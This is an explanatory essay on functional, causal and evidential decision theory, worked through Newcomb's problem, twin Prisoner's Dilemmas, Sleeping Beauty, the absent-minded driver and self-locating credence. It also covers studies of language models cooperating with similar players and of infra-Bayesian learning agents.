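By step 4 the FDT agent is 99% sure that the box is full, but it still doesn't take both boxes. To imagine taking both, it has to imagine F having a different output, and then Omega's prediction would probably have been different too. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the two-boxer's argument to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. They do not suppose that any signal travels back in time.

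A defender of CDT will say that this comparison assumes its conclusion, since the contents of a box are already settled and the agent should hold settled physical facts constant. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that dominance cannot decide the matter, because what counts as dominant depends on how one imagines the alternative acts. They would rather judge the theories by how much money agents who follow them win, but two-boxers have never accepted that standard.

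### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and know that they reason in the same way. Each either cooperates or defects. The agent's own winnings are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

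These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of Omega's prediction. A CDT agent defects because defecting earns her $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin does the same, so each leaves with $1,000.

The FDT agent draws arrows from F to both players' choices. If she sets F to "cooperate", both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If she sets it to "defect", both defect and she gets $1,000, so she cooperates. With an exact copy, she doesn't consider the two outcomes in which the players choose differently.

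According to Cooper and colleagues, under the argument that you may be the copy, an agent can influence either its own physical choice or the prediction, but never both, whereas under FDT and its relatives it influences both at once. An agent unsure whether it is the copy averages the $1,000 loss and the $1,000,000 gain from one-boxing, which is how it reached $499,500, while an FDT agent facing a perfect predictor adds them for a net gain of $999,000.

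Both methods recommend one box in Newcomb's problem if the copy cares about the original's winnings. They can disagree about the twins if each twin wants money only for herself. A CDT agent who is unsure which twin she is still has no reason to cooperate, because cooperating costs her $1,000 and benefits only the other twin. An FDT agent cooperates because the output that costs her $1,000 also brings her the other twin's cooperation. For the same reason, a selfish FDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, while a selfish CDT agent takes both, even if it is unsure whether it is the copy.

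### Where FDT parts from EDT and CDT

So far FDT has agreed with EDT. Philosophers traditionally use the smoking lesion problem to separate the two, but Yudkowsky and Soares advise them to drop it. The problem requires an agent who does not know her own desires. Also, if everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so the correlation that is supposed to deter her from smoking would not exist.

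They prefer a blackmail case. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor, known for honesty, finds out whether the rumour is true. The predictor sends her a letter only if either the house is sound and she will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or the house has termites and she will not pay. She receives the letter, which explains all this.

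An EDT agent pays. Given that she holds the letter, paying means the house is sound and refusing means it has termites, and she would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000. For the FDT agent, the output of her procedure affects whether she pays and whether the letter arrives, but not whether there are termites. If t is the probability of termites, her expected losses are

- paying: t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000
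- refusing: t × $1,000,000

She refuses, and so does a CDT agent. Her calculation keeps only the correlations that run through her own output. A defender of EDT can still point out that everyone who holds such a letter and pays has a sound house.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* takes its title from the case that separates FDT from CDT. Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow. Death has already perfectly predicted which city the man will be in and written it in his appointment book. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the man values survival at $1,000,000, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. Under CDT, he should flee if he expects to stay, because he takes Death's location as fixed in Damascus, and he should stay if he expects to flee. On Joyce's account, his deliberation settles when he is 50.05% confident that he will stay, because the two options then look equally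 good. If the man follows FDT instead, he reasons that Death will be wherever his decision procedure sends him, so he stays and saves the $1,000.

Now someone offers the man a truly random coin for $1. If he lets the coin choose the city, Death cannot predict his choice and he has a 50% chance of survival. The CDT agent turns the offer down, even though he knows that he will die without the coin. He evaluates each city as though Death's location were independent of his choice, so he already seems to have about an even chance. This case is more awkward for CDT than Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer can say that the million was never available to him, but this man could have bought a 50% chance of survival for $1.

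### Supposing what cannot happen

The output of a function on a given input is a matter of logic. If an agent's procedure returns "one box", there is no possible world in which the same procedure returns "two boxes" on the same input, just as there is none in which 6288 + 1048 is 3159. Step 3 of the FDT calculation therefore requires reasoning about what would follow from an impossibility. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. Their formula works if given the right diagram, but nobody yet has a general method for inferring the diagram from observation. They are somewhat reassured that mathematicians reason fluently about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction.

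In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe how such reasoning can go wrong for agents that are part of the world they reason about. In their example, a program can take $5 or $10. It looks for a proof that "if I take $5 I get x, and if I take $10 I get y" for some x larger than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

Let P be the statement "if I take $5 I get $5, and if I take $10 I get nothing". If P has a proof, the program will find it, given enough time, and take the $5. The first half of P is then true, and so is the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if P has a proof, P is true. By Löb's theorem, if you can prove this about a statement, you can prove the statement itself. P therefore has a proof, and the program takes the $5.

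More computation does not correct the mistake, because the program never takes the $10 and so never observes what would have happened. An FDT agent with the right diagram would avoid the mistake, because it sets F directly instead of reasoning from a false statement. The source of the diagram therefore matters even more.

### Which processes run the same procedure?

Each arrow from F means that some physical process depends on the agent's procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares draw such arrows to systems that compute the same function as the agent. Soares and Levinstein admit that a full version of FDT needs a notion of similarity between algorithms, which they leave to later work. Demski and Garrabrant note that even when two robots have the same code and the same experiences, what you think you control depends on where you draw the boundary around "yourself".

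Matching outputs don't show that two systems are running the same computation. A sticker that reads "7336" matches every calculator working on 6288 + 1048, but it would read "7336" whatever the sum was. Similarly, a partner who always cooperates will match an agent who cooperates, but an FDT agent should defect against that partner and collect $1,001,000. The calculator, unlike the sticker, would have shown something else if the sum had been different. But it is impossible for the sum to be different, and FDT has no general account of what would follow from an impossibility. An agent unsure whether Omega's model is like the calculator or the sticker can't find out just by checking how often the model's output matches its own.

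**Imprecise simulations.** Suppose Omega's simulation of the agent makes the same choice as the agent 99% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the simulation as running the agent's procedure, F, with occasional errors, like a calculator that cosmic rays sometimes disrupt. But it might instead be running, without error, a slightly different procedure that gives the same answer in 99% of cases. Changing F changes the prediction under the first description, except when an error occurs, but it is unclear whether it does so at all under the second. The physical facts may fit both descriptions.

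Soares replies to such worries that Omega need only model the part of the agent that decides. If asked to draw anything they liked, a person and a copy of their whole mind would draw the same picture. Few other things would draw that picture, but many will make the same choice in a simple problem, because the choice comes from a much smaller piece of reasoning. Soares imagines Omega's little sister Omicron, who can't predict what you would draw but can easily predict how many boxes you will take. He would say that the shared reasoning controls both you and Omicron's prediction, and that it is misleading to say that you, with all your memories and habits, control the prediction.

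This is a good answer for agents who have a settled method. It also explains why the letter-counter in Aaronson's story is so hard to predict, because his memories have become part of the procedure. Soares accepts that much more of a person is involved in the choice when they are still wavering between theories. So the size of "the part that decides" varies between agents, and a predictor that models a committed FDT agent perfectly may hardly model an undecided one at all.

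**Encrypted simulations.** Some forms of encryption let a computer calculate with encrypted data and produce an encrypted answer. Omega could run the agent's procedure this way, so that nobody without the key could find anything resembling the agent in the machine. If Omega decrypts the answer and uses it to decide what to put in the box, the contents still depend on the procedure, so the FDT agent takes one box.

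But with a complicated enough key, one could read the agent's procedure into almost any process, including the weather, even though the key would supply all of the calculation. Any definition of "running the same procedure" therefore needs to limit how much of the calculation the key may supply, and FDT does not yet provide such a limit.

**Predictors that reason.** A programmer can predict a long program's output without running it if they can see that it always ends by printing 42. Omega might likewise prove that an agent's procedure returns "one box". An FDT agent treats this prediction as depending on the procedure's output, because no sound proof of "one box" would exist if the procedure returned "two boxes". The argument from being the copy is harder to apply here, since Omega's proof doesn't seem to contain anyone the agent could be. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might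 identify with the prediction anyway, on the grounds that only functional properties matter for whether something counts as the agent.

They also show how a theorist can avoid a yes-or-no answer. In their framework, a function specifies how likely each other part of the world is to choose an act, given how likely the agent is to choose it. If the function always returns the same probability it is given, that part of the world is in effect a copy. The framework does not specify what each part observes, so it does not distinguish an exact copy, which observes everything the agent observes, from a "decision theoretic" copy, which only acts the same way whenever it matters. The function handles partial dependence neatly, but it is part of the problem's description, and an agent in the world would still have to discover it.

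**Mere correlates.** Suppose Omega bases its prediction only on a gene that is more common in one-boxers. The agent's output does not alter the gene, which seems to favor taking both boxes under FDT. The prediction can still depend on the agent's procedure, however, because Omega had to learn what the gene indicates by watching earlier carriers. If many of them reasoned as the agent does, a different output from that reasoning would have changed their choices too, and Omega would have learned something else about the gene. The FDT agent therefore faces the original question again, because it needs to know how many of those carriers were running its procedure before it can choose between one box and two.

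### Ordinary partners

Two ordinary people in a Prisoner's Dilemma are not copies of each other, and each knows which person they are. Neal's reasoning for taking both boxes against a statistical predictor therefore supports defecting. Their choices may correlate because they come from similar backgrounds, but neither person's choice places either of them in a more cooperative group.

An FDT agent could accept all of this and still cooperate. Let q be the probability that the partner's choice comes from the same procedure as hers, and suppose that otherwise the partner chooses independently. With the payoffs above, cooperating gains her $999,000 if they share a procedure and costs her $1,000 if they do not:

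q × $999,000 − (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 − $1,000

Cooperation is better whenever q is above 0.001. The threshold is much higher when the stakes are less lopsided. For example, mutual cooperation might give each agent 3 points and mutual defection 2, while a lone defector gets 5 and the lone cooperator gets 0. Cooperating is then 1 point better than defecting if the agents share a procedure and 2 points worse if they don't, so the threshold is 2/3.

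So for the larger stakes, defection against ordinary partners requires q to be nearly zero. Soares's small piece of shared reasoning makes a value above 0.001 look plausible for two people who both know some decision theory. But most people deciding whether to betray a partner act out of loyalty, fear or habit, and two such people probably don't share any procedure in the sense FDT needs. Because q has no definition, it is hard to estimate even roughly.

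### Language models told how similar they are

Computer programs come closer to the philosophers' twins than people do, because many can run the same code. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models, programs that generate text, cooperate more when told that another player resembles them. Nine models each played a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma after being given a score for their similarity to the other player, which ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The researchers sampled each decision ten times. In this first experiment, the scores were simply stated in the prompt and weren't based on any measurement.

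| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | From never at 0% to always at 100%, reaching full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% cooperation when the score is 80%, then falls back to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects at every score |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices at every score, with cooperation rising slowly |

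When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

The models' written reasoning suggests that most of this cooperation was self-interested. A second language model checked the reasoning for 17 kinds of justification and found the pursuit of individual gain throughout, with hardly any appeal to the players' joint welfare. The argument that "we will reason alike, so we should both cooperate" became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker and defected even at 100%, much as a CDT agent would.

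Several models interpreted the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. For the remaining cases, they most often assumed that the other player would defect, though in a few traces they assumed it would do the opposite of whatever they did. With the 3, 2, 5 and 0 points used above, the first assumption makes cooperation worthwhile above a score of 67%, and the second only above 83%. One can therefore infer little about a model's decision theory from its switching point without also knowing how it interpreted the score.

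Kundu and colleagues then based the scores on actual behaviour, comparing the models' answers on tests ranging from moral dilemmas to science and personality. The choice of test made little or no difference to cooperation, and Gemini and Claude responded even to random scores. In some runs, three models cooperated after being told only that a score existed but was unavailable. An FDT agent would want to know whether the score measured agreement in the reasoning behind this particular choice, and similar answers on a personality test are weak evidence of that. Kundu and colleagues also cite work by Za, Panos and Cuheln, who found that cooperation depended on expecting shared reasoning, not on being the same model. This is closer to what FDT recommends.

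The experiment shows that several current models act on similarity in a way that CDT does not allow. It does not distinguish EDT from FDT, because both recommend cooperating with a close enough copy. Distinguishing them would require a case like the termite letter, where the agent's choice is good evidence about a fact that does not depend on its decision procedure. The models' choices also cannot show which theory is correct. The models were very probably trained on the philosophical arguments, and their agreement with one side is no more decisive than that of professional philosophers, who disagree about Newcomb's problem.

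### A learning agent that plans for the worst

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a different sort of program. Reinforcement learning trains an agent through rewards, and its standard theory assumes that the environment reacts to what the agent does and not to its policy, the rule by which it chooses. Omega breaks this assumption by responding to the policy. They cite work by Bell and others on agents that learn a value for each act. In Newcomb-like environments, such agents can only settle on policies that still look best once the agent expects to follow them, and these policies may not earn the most.

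An infra-Bayesian agent keeps a set of hypotheses to which it need not assign probabilities. It values each policy by the worst result that any hypothesis in the set allows, then picks the policy whose worst result is best. Each hypothesis gives a policy with return f the value

λ × E(f) + b

where λ is a weight and b is a constant. When the agent observes something that rules out part of the future, it adds the expected value of the excluded part to b instead of forgetting it. This keeps its later choices in line with the plan it would have made at the start, an aim it shares with updateless decision theory.

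Aryal and colleagues implemented the design for small problems with a finite number of outcomes. They report that their agent had lower worst-case regret than classical learners in an environment with unknown probabilities. Regret is the gap between what an agent earns and what the best policy would have earned. In Newcomb's problem, their agent found the optimal strategy and outperformed agents that used classical decision theories.

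This success depends on the link between policy and prediction, not just on caution about the worst case. Suppose Omega is perfect, but the agent treats the contents of the opaque box as unknown and unconnected with its policy. One-boxing then yields at worst $0 and two-boxing at worst $1,000, so the cautious agent takes both boxes. If its hypotheses instead tie the prediction to its policy, one-boxing guarantees $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, so it takes one box. In FDT, the arrow from F to the prediction provides this link.

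The experiment shows that engineers can build such a link into a working learner. But "optimal" here means earning the highest reward, which two-boxers reject as a test of rationality. EDT, FDT and the ex ante policy also all recommend the same choice in Newcomb's problem, so an experiment could favour one of them only in an environment where they earn different amounts.

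## How the number of runs enters the calculation

When Omega always runs one copy, two individuals face the boxes, and the agent can give equal credence to being the original and being the copy. The calculation is harder if Omega runs a copy only some of the time, because the agent doesn't know whether a copy exists or, if one does, whether it is that copy. Philosophers disagree about how to combine these two uncertainties and usually debate the question using the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, which Adam Elga discussed in a 2000 paper.

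### Sleeping Beauty

Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails. On the second waking, she has no memory of the first. Beauty knows all this. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

Halfers answer 1/2 because Beauty knew she would wake at least once however the coin landed, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. David Lewis defended this answer in 2001, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later did too. Thirders answer 1/3 because in a thousand runs of the experiment, about 500 awakenings would follow heads and about 1,000 would follow tails.

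Neal (2006) considers the case for 1/3 conclusive, and part of that case concerns betting. Suppose that at every awakening Beauty can pay c dollars for a ticket worth $1 if the coin landed heads. She buys one ticket if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, so her average profit is ½ × (1 − c) − ½ × 2c, and she breaks even when c is 1/3. A halfer can reply that this price reflects the number of tickets she will buy as well as the probability of heads.

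Under Neal's own principle, full non-indexical conditioning, a reasoner takes into account everything she remembers, but only as evidence that somebody has exactly these memories. Beauty's two awakenings on tails would differ in small ways, such as a noise in the corridor or a stray thought. If each awakening has a tiny chance e of producing exactly the experience she is having now, the chance that such an experience occurs is e on heads and almost 2e on tails, which makes the probability of heads very nearly 1/3. If the two awakenings on tails were perfect duplicates, her experience would be no more likely on tails than on heads, and the same principle would give 1/2. Neal can apply the argument for 1/3 to human copies because he doubts that Omega could make a perfect one.

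Both answers lead to awkward conclusions in related cases. Bostrom objects to thirding with the example of a presumptuous philosopher. Two theories of the universe are equally plausible on ordinary evidence, but one predicts about ten trillion intelligent species and the other about ten. A philosopher who reasons like a thirder takes his own existence as evidence for the theory with more species and considers it a trillion times likelier. Almost no experiment could change his mind, because the chance that fraud or bad luck produced the result is far greater than one in a trillion.

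Halfers have to deal with the Doomsday Argument, according to which you should expect extinction sooner than the ordinary evidence suggests. You are roughly the 60 billionth human, and being that early is more likely if only a few hundred billion humans ever live than if hundreds of trillions do. Thirding cancels this effect because it makes a more populous future more likely. Neal finds the Doomsday Argument absurd, mainly because its result depends on an arbitrary choice of whom to count as a fellow observer. He thinks we can draw no clear conclusion from the presumptuous philosopher's case when the two theories disagree about the size of the universe.

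### An Omega that copies the agent only on tails

Cooper and colleagues build the structure of Sleeping Beauty into Newcomb's problem. Their Omega is right 75% of the time and could reach that accuracy by tossing a fair coin. On tails, Omega simulates the agent and fills the opaque box if the simulation takes one box. On heads, it runs no simulation and tosses another coin to decide whether to fill the box. A one-boxer then finds the box full with probability ½ + ½ × ½ = 0.75, and a two-boxer with probability ½ × ½ = 0.25.

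The agent could be in any of three positions.

| | Original, heads | Original, tails | Copy, tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence under halfing | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Credence under thirding | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Assume again that the copy and the original have shared preferences, so one-boxing costs $1,000 if the agent is the original and gains the large prize if it is the copy. If the prize is the usual $1 million, CDT values one-boxing at $249,250 more than two-boxing under halfing, and at about $332,667 more under thirding. A CDT agent takes one box under either rule, so the choice of rule seems not to matter.

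At smaller stakes it does. Suppose the opaque box holds either $2,500 or nothing. Judged in advance, one-boxing is worth 0.75 × $2,500 = $1,875 and two-boxing is worth 0.25 × $2,500 + $1,000 = $1,625, so the best plan is to take one box. For a CDT agent standing in front of the boxes, the advantage of one-boxing is

- under thirding: 1/3 × $2,500 − 2/3 × $1,000 = about $167
- under halfing: 1/4 × $2,500 − 3/4 × $1,000 = −$125

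The thirder takes one box and the halfer takes both, which costs the halfer $250 on average.

The thirder succeeds because thirding weights each position by how often somebody is in it, which is also how much that position contributes to the value of the plan. On average 1.5 individuals make this decision, one on heads and two on tails. Multiplying the advantage the thirder calculates by 1.5 gives $250, the difference between the two plans.

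EDT reverses the pattern because it also treats the agent's choice as evidence of the copy's choice. Under halfing, an EDT agent values one-boxing at ½ × $1,250 + ½ × $2,500 = $1,875 and two-boxing at ½ × $2,250 + ½ × $1,000 = $1,625, which match the planner's figures. Under thirding, the agent also raises the probability of tails to 2/3, and so counts the copy twice. The table shows how large the prize in the opaque box must be for each agent to one-box.

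| Way of deciding | Takes one box if the large prize exceeds |
|---|---|
| Ex ante policy | $2,000 |
| CDT with thirding | $2,000 |
| CDT with halfing | $3,000 |
| EDT with halfing | $2,000 |
| EDT with thirding | $1,500 |

Agreement with the best plan therefore favours thirding only for someone who already accepts CDT. It can't settle what Beauty should believe.

Extra simulations raise the CDT halfer's threshold but not the thirder's. Suppose that on tails Omega runs n simulations, picks one at random, and follows its choice. The value of each plan stays the same. As n grows, a thirder becomes more confident that the coin landed tails, rather like the presumptuous philosopher, but each simulation has only a 1/n chance of being picked. These effects cancel, so the thirder's threshold stays at $2,000. The halfer's credence in tails stays at 1/2 while each simulation's influence shrinks, so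 the threshold rises to (n + 2) × $1,000. With a thousand simulations it is $1,002,000, so a CDT halfer takes both boxes even when the prize is the usual million dollars.

Even a simulation that Omega ignores can change the halfer's choice. With a single simulation and a prize of $2,500, the halfer takes both boxes. If Omega also runs the simulation on heads but ignores the result, the agent has credence 1/2 that it is the original and 1/4 that it is a simulation that counts. One-boxing is then worth ¼ × $2,500 − ½ × $1,000 = $125 more than two-boxing, so the halfer takes one box, even though the extra simulation doesn't affect the winnings. Under thirding, the ignored simulation reduces the advantage of one-boxing from $167 to $125, so the thirder still takes one box.

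### The absent-minded driver

CDT with thirding matches the best plan well beyond this example. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved a general version in 1997, in a paper on agents who forget. Their best-known example is a driver heading home on a motorway with two exits. The first exit leads to a dangerous district, worth 0 to him, the second leads home, worth 4, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and at each one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

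A plan of always exiting gets him 0, and a plan of always continuing gets him 1. He can do better by leaving the matter to chance. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is

4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when p is 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Suppose he is at an exit and expects to follow this plan. On average he makes one decision at the first exit and 2/3 of a decision at the second, so thirding gives him a credence of 3/5 in being at the first and 2/5 in being at the second. Exiting is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing from the first exit is worth ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1 = 2, because he will then reach the second and follow the plan there. Continuing from the second is worth 1. Overall, continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. The two acts are worth the same, so he has no reason to abandon the plan.

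A halfer reasons that with probability 1/3 he makes one decision, at the first exit, and with probability 2/3 he makes two. His credence that he is at the first exit is therefore 2/3. Continuing then looks worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so he abandons the plan and continues.

To see why thirding works, imagine raising p very slightly at both exits. The change in the plan's value is the sum, over the exits, of how often the driver is there multiplied by what he gains by continuing there while everything else stays fixed. CDT calculates those separate gains, and thirding supplies weights in proportion to how often he is there. For a CDT driver who thirds and expects to continue with probability p, continuing beats exiting by

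(4 − 6p) / (1 + p)

The numerator is the slope of the payoff curve 4p − 3p², and the denominator is the average number of decisions he makes. At the top of the curve the slope is zero, so the two acts look equally good.

Cooper and colleagues call a policy compatible with CDT, or ratifiable, if an agent who expects to follow it finds no act better than those it prescribes. Piccione and Rubinstein showed that the ex ante optimal policy is always compatible with CDT plus thirding, provided that everything that depends on the agent's policy is an exact copy of the agent. In 2022 Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that the compatible policies are exactly those from which the ex ante value does not slope upwards in the direction of any act. The optimal policy meets this condition, but so can a policy at a lower local maximum or at a local minimum, where the slope is also zero.

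### Three simulations and a majority vote

Neal describes an Omega that runs three imperfect simulations, with some randomness in each, and fills the opaque box if at least two take one box. He considers only the randomness that comes from the agents' deciding by chance. If the original and the three simulations each take one box with probability p, at least two simulations do so with probability q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³, and the original's expected winnings are $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p).

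Certain one-boxing is worth $1,000,000, but taking both boxes on rare, random occasions is worth slightly more. A single simulation that takes both boxes doesn't change the prediction, because the other two outvote it, while an original that takes both gains $1,000. The best probability of one-boxing, p, is about 0.99983, which means taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times. The expected winnings are then $1,000,000.08. Randomising adds about 17 cents in expected small prizes, minus an expected loss of about eight cents from the risk that two simulations both take both boxes. If the large prize were $2,500, the best p would be about 0.93, and randomising would be worth about $35 more than certain one-boxing.

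Neal argues that this refutes the idea that the original and its simulations are one person who must make a single choice. The objection works against that argument for taking one box. FDT can accommodate it by letting the function output a probability, which each run applies with its own random draw.

From the inside, the agent is one of four individuals. It has a credence of 1/4 that it is the original and 3/4 that it is a simulation, whose vote matters only if the other two split. According to Neal, the expected gain from one-boxing is

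−¼ × $1,000 + ¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000

CDT and EDT give the same figure here because he assumes that the agent's evidence about the others comes from the probability it uses, not from the result of its random draw. The gain is zero at p = 0.99983, so an agent who expects everyone to randomise with this probability is indifferent to the result of its own draw.

But at p = 0 the expression equals −$250. An agent who is sure that all the others will take both boxes also prefers to take both, since no single vote can fill the box. Two-boxing by everyone is therefore self-consistent, although it earns $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. The expression also equals −$250 at p = 1, so certain one-boxing is not self-consistent. The gain is zero at one other point, near p = 0.00017, which is the worst policy of all.

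| Probability of one-boxing | Expected winnings | Compatible with CDT and thirding? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | Yes |
| About 0.00017 | $999.92 | Yes |
| About 0.99983 | $1,000,000.08 | Yes |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | No |

So the theorem guarantees that a CDT agent who has arrived at the best policy will stay there, but not that the agent will arrive. Neal points out that this policy is stable, meaning that an agent who considers a slightly higher or lower p has reason to move back towards it. The same expression is positive for every p between 0.00017 and 0.99983, so an agent who starts deliberating with even a 1% chance of one-boxing has reason to keep raising it. An agent gets stuck at two-boxing only if it is already almost certain to take both boxes, as a committed two-boxer may well be.

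Agents can get stuck when simulations vote on what goes into the box, because the simulations must then coordinate. This can't happen with a single simulation, since its choice always decides the contents. An ex ante planner also avoids the problem by comparing whole policies, setting p for everyone at once.

### Twins who are only partly alike

Most things that resemble an agent aren't copies of it, even inexact ones. Cooper and colleagues ask whether self-locating credence can still lead a CDT agent to accept the best policy when another person's choice depends only loosely on the agent's.

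Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical twins, with the 3, 2, 5 and 0 points used earlier. Dorothea decides once. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming new memories and decides twice, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate at each awakening with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

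This is 1/6 when Dorothea is certain to defect and rises to 5/6 when she is certain to cooperate. Theodora is like her sister, but more indecisive.

A simple mechanism would produce exactly this curve. At each awakening, Theodora runs three simulations of Dorothea and notes what the majority do. Theodora then does the same with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. Two awakenings give six simulations, or seven individuals including Dorothea herself. Under thirding, Dorothea therefore has a credence of 1/7 that she is the real Dorothea and 6/7 that she is a simulation in her sister's mind.

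If she is herself, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two at that awakening split, and even then it shifts Theodora's probability of cooperating by only 2/3. Theodora must also cooperate at her other awakening. If all of this goes well, the real Dorothea gains 3. The expected gain from cooperating is therefore

6/7 × 3 × ⅔ × 2p(1 − p) × F(p) − 1/7 × 2

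Three policies are compatible with CDT: always defecting, worth about 2.08; cooperating with probability about 0.36, worth about 1.68; and cooperating with probability about 0.88, worth about 2.19. The third is the best possible policy, which the theorem guarantees is compatible with CDT, and the second is the worst possible. The range of starting probabilities that lead to defection is much wider than in Neal's example. A Dorothea who starts out less than 36% likely to cooperate has reason to keep lowering that probability until she always defects, though she then loses only about 0.11 compared with the best policy.

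Dorothea cooperates because she might be a simulation of Dorothea inside Theodora, and those simulations want what Dorothea wants. This assumes more than uncertainty about which twin she is. That uncertainty alone would give her no reason to cooperate, because both twins are selfish. Theodora need not literally run the simulations if Cooper and colleagues are right that only function matters here.

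The number of simulations in the model is partly arbitrary. Theodora could run four at each awakening and ignore one, which would lower Dorothea's credence in being herself from 1/7 to 1/9. Cooper and colleagues prove that such changes never affect which policies are compatible. Dorothea gives some credence to being an ignored simulation, but that simulation's choice has no effect, so all the gains and losses shrink in proportion.

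Some kinds of dependence can't be modeled exactly with any finite number of simulations. Suppose Theodora always cooperated when Dorothea tossed a fair coin, but never when Dorothea was certain to cooperate or certain to defect. Simulations of a coin-tossing Dorothea would sometimes all cooperate by chance, and Theodora then couldn't tell her from a Dorothea who always cooperates. Cooper and colleagues show that an exact model requires the dependence to be a polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients.

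The dependence can also involve a square root. In one example, Dorothea takes a medicine that makes her choose at random with probability 0.2, so a plan to cooperate with probability p yields cooperation with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She expects Theodora to cooperate at both awakenings with this same probability, and therefore at each awakening with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). No finite set of simulations reproduces this exactly, but larger sets can approximate it as closely as one likes. If the dependence is continuous, the best policies for the approximate problems approach the best policies for the real one.

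Their more general method, Generalised Generalised Thirding, does without simulations. It looks only at how another part of the world responds to a small change in the agent's policy. Let π be the agent's policy and F(π) the other party's. If the agent shifts slightly towards act a, by a fraction ε, then

F(π + ε(a − π)) ≈ F(π) + ε × ρ × (τ(a) − F(π))

Here τ(a) is the policy that the other party moves towards, and ρ is how fast that party moves relative to the agent. The agent's credence that it is at a given decision point is proportional to ρ multiplied by the expected number of times that point occurs. Ordinary thirding is the special case where everyone is a copy and every ρ is 1.

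For the medicated twins, ρ can be 0.8 for Dorothea and 2 for Theodora at each awakening. Dorothea's credence that she is Dorothea is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 2 + 2) = 1/6. If she is Dorothea, cooperating lowers her payoff by 2. If she is Theodora, cooperating raises the chance that both awakenings end in cooperation by 0.2, which is worth 0.6 to her. The expected gain is 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6, whatever p is. Cooperating with certainty is therefore the only compatible policy, and it is also the best one.

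Under this method, the best policy is compatible with CDT whenever the dependence is smooth enough to have a slope everywhere. The credences are harder to take literally, because they depend on the choice of model, which is odd if self-locating credence is a belief about where one is. Cooper and colleagues also analyse the medicated twins with simulations that match the dependence only near one policy, and there Dorothea's credence in being herself is 1/3 instead of 1/6. Both figures support cooperation. Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies, but they require that the beliefs not depend on the payoffs, so nobody can adjust them to suit a particular prize.

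### Offers that no credence can handle

These results assume that the original and its copies can randomise independently. Cooper and colleagues show what happens when they can't, using an offer in which the agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes. Omega simulates the agent and puts $3 in whichever box the simulation leaves behind. If the simulation takes neither, Omega chooses a box at random. An agent whose random choices are independent of the simulation's should pick a box by tossing a coin, which earns 50 cents on average. If the simulation's random choices always match the original's, every box the agent buys is empty, and the best plan is to buy nothing. But a CDT agent that might be the original still buys, because whatever it believes about the simulation, it sees at least an even chance of getting $3 for $1.

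A predictor whose response changes abruptly with the agent's probability of acting poses a different problem. In another of their cases, Omega gives the agent a bottle of wine, which it poisoned the day before if it foresaw any chance that the agent would drink. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to the agent, abstaining 0 and drinking poisoned wine −100. The best plan is never to drink, because even a tiny chance of drinking guarantees that the wine is poisoned.

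An agent who expects always to abstain believes that the wine is safe. If it is the one holding the bottle, it gains by drinking. If it is part of Omega's prediction, its choice makes no difference, since it expects the one with the bottle to abstain. So overall it prefers to drink, contrary to its plan. An agent who expects to drink, even occasionally, believes that the wine is poisoned and prefers to abstain.

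Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable rule for self-locating credence avoids this. They call a rule reasonable if it gives some credence to being an exact copy that exists, treats that copy's act as following the agent's own, and gives no credence to situations that the agent's policy makes impossible. A rule could keep the agent from drinking by making it suspect that the wine is poisoned after all, but that rule would violate the last condition.

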